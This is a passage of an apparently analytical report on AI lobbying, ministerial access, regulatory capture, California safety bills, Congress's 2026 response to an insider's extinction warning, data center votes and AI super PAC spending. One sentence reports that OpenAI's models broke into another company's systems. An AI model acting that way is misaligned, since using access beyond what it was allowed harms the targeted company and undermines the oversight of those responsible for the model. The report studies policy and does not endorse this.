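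Lobbying disclosures miss some contact with officials. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, explains in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* that people count as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who talks to the president a few times a year therefore doesn't have to register, and neither does a former official who advises a company on whom to call but makes no calls.

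Companies can also hire people who know the regulators personally. Tanglis and O'Grady report that a former chairman of the federal energy commission now runs a consulting firm that represents data center companies in discussions about the electricity market that the commission oversees. That work does not appear in lobbying records. A former senator and a former representative lead another industry coalition, formed in November 2025 to promote AI infrastructure.

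Lobbying records also contain little about direct contact with the president. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes a televised White House meeting on December 10, 2025, where the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman and technology executives pressed for more exports of American AI. The next day, President Trump signed an order meant to block state AI laws. He had supported both goals for months, so the meeting is better evidence that the lobbyist and executives had access to him than that they changed his mind.

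Companies can also make their case at congressional hearings. Committees publish their witness lists, so researchers can count how often companies, academics and safety groups testify about AI. These counts would need careful interpretation, because committee members often invite witnesses who will support their existing views. Ten company witnesses could reflect industry influence or a chairman's wish to question them in public.

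### Who British ministers meet

British ministers must publish lists of their meetings with outside organizations, which measure access more directly than American spending figures do. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI across the government in the lists for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, with 314 of them (about five a week) at the technology ministry. At that ministry, industry outnumbered other groups by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined, and ControlAI had none.

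The compilers' ties to ControlAI give them a reason to show that it faces powerful opposition. Their sources are official, public lists of meetings, but these usually describe each meeting in only a few words, and somebody had to decide which were about AI and who counted as industry. An independent recount of the same records would make the ratio more trustworthy.

The published figures can be partly checked against each other. If 28 meetings were with non-industry voices and industry had 8.7 times as many, industry had about 244. That leaves about 42 of the 314 unaccounted for, perhaps because they included both kinds of guest. If all 42 were with non-industry voices, the ratio would fall to about 3.5 to 1. Industry would still have a large lead, so the main finding doesn't depend on how the compilers classified those meetings.

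The purpose of the meetings matters more. The technology ministry is supposed to attract investment as well as make AI policy, so a minister may have met Google to ask for a new data center. lgonza and the co-author accept that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and isn't evidence of undue influence by itself. But their count leaves out informal contact and meetings with special advisers and MPs, so it probably understates how often companies spoke to people in government.

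The closest comparison for someone who wants to write a letter is the mail the ministry received from MPs and peers. Those letters far outnumbered the ministry's meetings about AI, but most of the replies came late, and an official may have written them from a script. In the meetings, the companies could ask the minister a follow-up question.

### Organized interests that want regulation

The AI industry is divided over regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article acknowledges that some AI companies want more oversight. Anthropic, which spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, lists AI safety standards among its lobbying subjects. It has also given $40 million to a super PAC that backs candidates who favor AI rules, according to the New York Post article *Anthropic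 splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about 20 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying from April to June.

Companies also disagree on narrower questions. Anthropic has argued for strict limits on exporting advanced chips, while Nvidia, which makes them, wants to sell them abroad. Music industry groups lobby heavily to stop AI companies from using copyrighted songs without payment, as Bloomberg Government reports. A senator's staff could easily get a different request from each of these interests.

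Spending doesn't guarantee a good relationship with the government either. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and more than $1 million a quarter in late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. For part of that period, it was in an open dispute with the administration. It may have spent more because it was losing, in which case high spending would indicate weak influence.

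Groups that warn about advanced AI are organized interests too. ControlAI employs staff to brief politicians, and other groups depend on very wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It has also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in congressional offices and federal agencies.

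The experiment with veterans' bills suggests that placing experts could be a more effective way to spend money than hiring lobbyists, since legislators responded to a staffer and ignored an advocate. Placing experts also raises the same question about accountability, because a philanthropist has some say in which experts a legislator hears, even if a fellow whose salary comes from outside Congress gives excellent and honest advice.

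Companies and their trade groups still have most of the lobbyists, and in Britain they have most of the ministerial meetings. But the presence of well-funded safety groups makes it harder to tell whether worried citizens have influenced policy. If Congress passed a law on AI safety after thousands of letters and millions of dollars from Anthropic, nobody could easily say which had mattered. Donors and citizens can also want different things. A philanthropist concerned about extinction may put little money into stopping job losses, though many more people worry about their jobs.

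### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when the officials who are supposed to regulate an industry come to serve it at the public's expense. Critics make this charge about AI in two nearly opposite ways. Groups such as Public Citizen say companies are using their influence to prevent rules, while others say leading companies want rules to hold back their competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further, arguing that big companies have no need to capture AI regulations because they originated them.

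The second charge is plausible for some rules. A $2 million annual safety audit would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer that brings in $10 billion a year, but 20% from a startup that brings in $10 million. A law can avoid this by exempting small developers, so a bill's exemptions are better evidence on this point than guesses about a company's motives. A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. Independent safety standards are very popular, so a legislator who votes for them is hardly betraying the public just because Anthropic wants them too.

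The first charge fits public opinion better, since most Americans want more regulation than they have. But to show capture, critics would also have to show that officials would have acted differently without the industry's influence. The American evidence on AI mostly covers spending and the number of lobbyists, and the British evidence covers meetings. Officials who already believed regulation would harm growth would produce the same records, because they would welcome companies and turn down safety groups.

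Defenders of these meetings are right that officials need expertise. Few of the British politicians whom ControlAI briefed knew much about AI, and companies know things about their models that nobody else does. A minister who wrote rules without talking to these companies would probably write bad ones. That justifies some meetings, but it doesn't explain why ministers should hear from companies nearly nine times as often as from everyone else.

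A simple model shows how quickly the need for information runs out. Suppose that each side has ten important points, and every meeting covers one of its side's points at random. After n meetings, a minister would on average have heard this many of them:

points heard = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After 28 meetings, the figure is about 9.5, and after 244 it is practically 10. On these assumptions, the ministry learned almost nothing from the last 200 industry meetings. But under the same assumptions, 28 meetings were nearly enough for the other side, so the imbalance may do less harm to what ministers know than the ratio implies. It is more likely to affect what they think about every week and whose calls they return. The non-industry participants also had many different concerns, and loss of control may have come up in few or none of the 28 meetings.

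Governments can rely less on companies by employing their own experts. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, so a minister who hears from a company that a safety test is impossible can ask experts who don't sell AI. Legislatures could do the same on a smaller scale by hiring nonpartisan technical staff.

More detailed records would also make it easier to test the charge of capture. Because agencies publish the comments they receive, Yackee and Yackee could compare what businesses asked for with how federal rules changed. Lists of ministers' meetings name the company but not what it requested. If governments published those requests, researchers could check whether policy later moved toward them, and whether it was moving that way before the company met the minister.

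## Elections and public alarm as other routes to lawmakers

Officials can respond to public worry about AI even if they never read a letter about it. A governor may be thinking about the next campaign, and a member of Congress may react to a warning that fills the news for a week. Officials faced this kind of pressure in four episodes between 2024 and 2026. Companies and safety groups were active in all four, so it is hard to tell whether officials were responding to them or to the public.

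### California's two safety bills

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill by large margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

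Californians' support for the bill varied with who commissioned the poll. In polls by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, between 59% and 70% supported it. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, 28% were in favor and 46% against. The institute described the bill as requiring safety tests, while the Chamber described it as creating a new state agency and exposing small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. The institute's description was closer to what the bill did, but few respondents can have known the bill well enough not to be swayed by the wording.

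OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored it, and Elon Musk, Hollywood actors and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

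Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it, and the big companies fought it much less than they had fought SB 1047.

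Support for regulation was already high when Newsom vetoed the first bill, so public opinion alone can't explain why he signed the second, which was weaker and faced less opposition. Newsom may have given in to the industry in 2024, or he may have meant what he wrote in his veto message and followed the expert panel he appointed afterwards, which recommended transparency rules. Either account fits both decisions. He also had little to fear from California's voters in either year, because term limits barred him from running for governor again.

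Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that several possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed to release AI proposals in September 2026. Newsom, who would have a new set of voters to consider in a presidential campaign, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors had pressed for a single national approach. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

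The moratorium's defeat was in line with public opinion. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed the moratorium, found voters against it by about three to one. But the most prominent opponents were officials and organized groups. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators signed letters against it. Child safety groups, unions and the music industry also opposed it. Most people had probably never heard of the provision, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known it was in the bill when she voted for the bill.

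The lopsided count is weak evidence of how many senators disliked the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, so if every Democrat wanted to remove it, only four Republicans had to join them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a large music industry and a law protecting singers' voices from AI imitation, had agreed to a five-year version and then abandoned the deal. After that the moratorium was going to lose, so its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, and Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

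At least three things could plausibly have moved a handful of Republicans: their own governors, the interests Blackburn was protecting, and a belief that states should make their own laws. Voters' calls may also have helped, but offices don't publish tallies that would show it. The vote didn't settle the matter, since President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

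On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had worked there for four months and gave up his equity to speak out. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

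Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing. By September 17, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Stan reported in *Action, not vacation* (2026).

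Johnson and the other Republican leaders of the House did not plan a broad AI bill. The House had four working days left before a six-week break for the election, and Johnson intended to spend some of that time on a narrow bill on data centers. He told CNN that rushing to regulate AI in an emergency session would lose the race with China. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

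Some Democrats were unmoved as well. One, a ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party on a committee), told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Ranking members don't decide which bills get a hearing, but they often become the chairs who do when their party wins a majority. If a researcher from a leading AI company gets this reaction, a constituent who writes about extinction is unlikely to get a better one.

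### Whether lawmakers were hearing the public or insiders

The timing suggests that insiders prompted Congress's response, which came within days of one resignation. Americans had been uneasy about AI for years without Congress doing anything like this. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call the response a mass panic and ask why Congress doesn't use existing laws. They suspect that AI company leaders may want to slow down because of their companies' heavy spending rather than safety.

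That suspicion is reasonable for the chief executives, whose firms could benefit if everyone slowed down together. It fits Coxon less well, because a warning that costs the speaker money is more believable than one that might earn some, just as a letter is more believable when it takes effort to write.

But the insiders may have had this effect only because lawmakers already knew that voters were worried. The election was eight weeks away, and candidates in both parties had spent the summer responding to anger about data centers. Representative Ro Khanna, calling for an agreement with China, cited the American people's deep concern about AI. Some of the proposals also came before Coxon's warning. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, is dated September 3, five days earlier, and a bipartisan "kill switch" bill dates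 from July.

Those earlier proposals don't clearly show that the public influenced lawmakers more than insiders did, either. Representative Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the July bill after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Several AI company employees endorsed the Sanders bill.

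*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), citing an investigation by The Washington Sun, reports that a member of House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries' staff built an AI tool that read 114,647 social media posts over about six weeks. Most of the accounts belonged to House members and journalists, so the tool could tell Jeffries what Washington was talking about but very little about what constituents were writing. After Coxon's warning, it recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and advised Jeffries not to echo Coxon because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office says that he didn't know about the tool and that the office never used the material.

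Weekly counts of congressional mail about AI would help settle the question. If constituents were already writing in large numbers in August, lawmakers had heard from them before the insiders spoke. If the letters began on September 9, the public was reacting to the same news as Congress.

### Data center protests

Public pressure is much easier to see in the fight over data centers. Concerns about electricity rates, water and jobs crossed party lines, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and candidates in both parties ran advertisements against the projects. People protested at the Utah state capitol against a data center planned for Box Elder County. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions in Ohio on advertisements that called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted,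 "the face of data centers".

Officials changed course before anyone voted. PBS reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told regulators to make sure data centers didn't raise residents' electricity bills, and promised to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already linked complaints about data centers to regulation of AI itself in March, when they proposed halting construction nationwide until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

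On November 3, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

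A ballot measure avoids most of the ways a letter can fail, because no office has to log it and no official has to be persuaded. The 41 contests were not a random sample of the country, since opponents tend to organize where a company wants to build. Still, the results fit Gallup's earlier finding that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center in their area. No comparable ballot measure would let voters decide whether a company may train a more powerful model.

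### What AI super PACs spent

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. In the November midterms, which decide who controls Congress halfway through a president's term, super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent a combined $250 million. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes most of this, $170 million, to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a similar figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

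The AI money came mainly from two networks. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money went into campaigns. The New York Post described Anthropic's $40 million as going to a super PAC, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that none of it pay for elections.

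The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidate. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for the House in Manhattan. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who had run against regulation. The result does not show whether the advertisements hurt Bores or voters simply preferred Lasher.

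After that, both networks were quieter. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realized how unpopular AI was. Alternatively, it may have been using its money sensibly, since the primary decides who goes to Congress in a district where one party always wins, and a small sum for the certain winner in November may still earn some goodwill.

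Many of the advertisements funded by AI super PACs weren't about AI, so voters who responded to them were not expressing a view on it. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Utah Democrat for having fought against Trump's MAGA movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

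### Safe seats, close seats and win rates

White's race-by-race account, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), lists 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning. The side that crypto and AI groups backed lost nine of them. Three of those losses involved only crypto money, including the Ohio Senate race, where the crypto industry spent $64 million and Brown won anyway. The table shows the nine races with AI money, including what the groups spent in the primaries.

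| Race | AI group and what it spent | Outcome for the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: nearly $4.1 million for a Republican | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for a Republican | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for a Republican | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for a Republican | Lost |
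| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for a Republican | Lost |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First: $960,000 for a Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for a Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against the same Republican | Won |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First: $600,000 against a Republican | Won |
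| Colorado District 8 | You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation: $977,000 for the Democrat | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for a Republican | Won |

These groups spent about $7.6 million on losing sides and $2.5 million on winning ones. (Stan puts the South Carolina figure higher, at $4.8 million.) Party explains the results better than voters punishing candidates for taking AI money or rewarding supporters of regulation. Republicans lost eight of the nine races, so a group did well if it opposed Republicans and badly if it supported them, whatever its position on AI. For example, Public First lost in Alabama, where it supported a Republican, and won in Colorado, where it opposed one.

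Industry groups prefer to count every race. Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive:

overall win rate = (74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 ≈ 91%

A group's win rate depends almost entirely on how many safe seats it chooses. If Fairshake's money had no effect and it won half of the competitive races by luck, it would still have won 83 out of 92 races, or 90%. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Fairshake is a crypto group, but Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so the same caution would apply to any win rate it published.

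The losses in close races don't prove that the money was useless either. A candidate who lost by two points might have lost by four without it. A group may also care less about winning a particular seat than about making other legislators afraid to oppose it or getting its calls returned. In the experiment with CREDO's members, the word "donors" was enough to bring senior officials to a meeting. A legislator in a safe seat who got $150,000 of supportive advertising might be at least as willing to meet.

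### Did AI decide anyone's vote?

Surveys seem to conflict on how much AI matters to voters. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) had similarly found that AI was the top issue for 1% and one of the top two for 4%. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that over half of voters called data centers a major factor.

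Both can be right, because a voter can name many major factors but only one main reason. The CBS figure shows that people were thinking about data centers, but not that the issue changed anyone's choice.

Most voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Democrats. CBS News concludes from this that the opposition benefited the party, but the same result could occur without data centers changing any votes. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters were always going to choose the Democrat, and 85% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 60% of the Republican's voters. Democrats would then win 61% of the opponents. The same exit polls found that most Republicans opposed data centers and still voted Republican.

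Two other claims also fail to show that data centers decided votes. A Hart Research exit poll commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports, but a party can lead on an issue that few people vote on. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those Democrats were running in a very good year for their party, and Abbott lost in Texas even though he too had become tougher on data centers.

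Data centers could still have decided a few close races, because the margin moves by two points if one voter in 100 switches from one party to the other. To find out whether that happened, pollsters would have to interview the same people before and after the campaign and compare those who saw a data center proposed nearby with similar people who didn't.

The evidence is better on what voters meant when they complained about AI. They talked about electricity bills, water and the environment. An AP-NORC poll that Cappelletti cites found 53% extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members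 in Michigan who feared that AI would take the jobs they were training for.

Catastrophic risk hardly appears in these accounts. Mamo thought that people were angry because the world seemed to be slipping out of their control, and Persily thought that wider anxieties about AI influenced how they saw the data centers. Either could include some fear of advanced systems, especially so soon after the warnings in September. But a newly elected official will find in the results a clear demand to stop a data center, some demand to protect jobs, and no clear demand about superintelligence. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents did put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. That gives lawmakers permission to regulate, but leaves the choice of rules to the people involved when Congress writes them.

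### How the industry read the results

Before the election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reports. But Public First also backed losing candidates, some of them rejected by the same voters who rejected Leading the Future's Republicans. The results were bad for Leading the Future, which began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, but they don't amount to a vote for Public First's policies.

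Mamo thinks technology executives are partly to blame for this because they warned publicly about job losses without explaining how ordinary people would benefit. Companies that accept this view could respond with better advertising instead of better safeguards. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, expects technology companies to keep supporting both parties so that any regulation stays mild. That would fit what they did in 2026, when each of the two main networks had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

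### What the next Congress inherits

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. The table lists the main federal proposals on advanced AI and their last reported status.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers of the most powerful systems able to slow or shut them down, and let the government order it | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
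| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new department sets safety rules | Unveiled on September 23, 2026, without a bill number |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Introduced on September 3, 2026 |
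| Select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Bring work on AI together in one bipartisan committee | Still a proposal on November 20, 2026 |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to its sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year, but in mid-September no AI bill was close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

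The Sanders and Casar bill is much more ambitious, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, this could cover models that companies already sell, so the definition alone would cause a long dispute. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes one ally, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Gottheimer and Lawler bill is at the other extreme, and Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore its guidelines.

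Investigations will probably come before laws, because a committee can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. A law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are collecting Democrats' plans for investigations in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Jeffries, for example, has promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and its dealings with the Commerce Department.

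Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly on AI. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for the House and Senate to form a select committee together. In September, Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance, although some members worried that it would take work from existing committees.

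A select committee could give Congress the expertise it lacks. It would also make a few members much more important than the rest, and most people worried about AI wouldn't be their constituents. The ranking member who dismissed Coxon liked the idea because staff could then leave AI to the committee instead of spending time learning about it. In an office like that one, staff who received a letter about losing control of AI would have even less reason to understand it.
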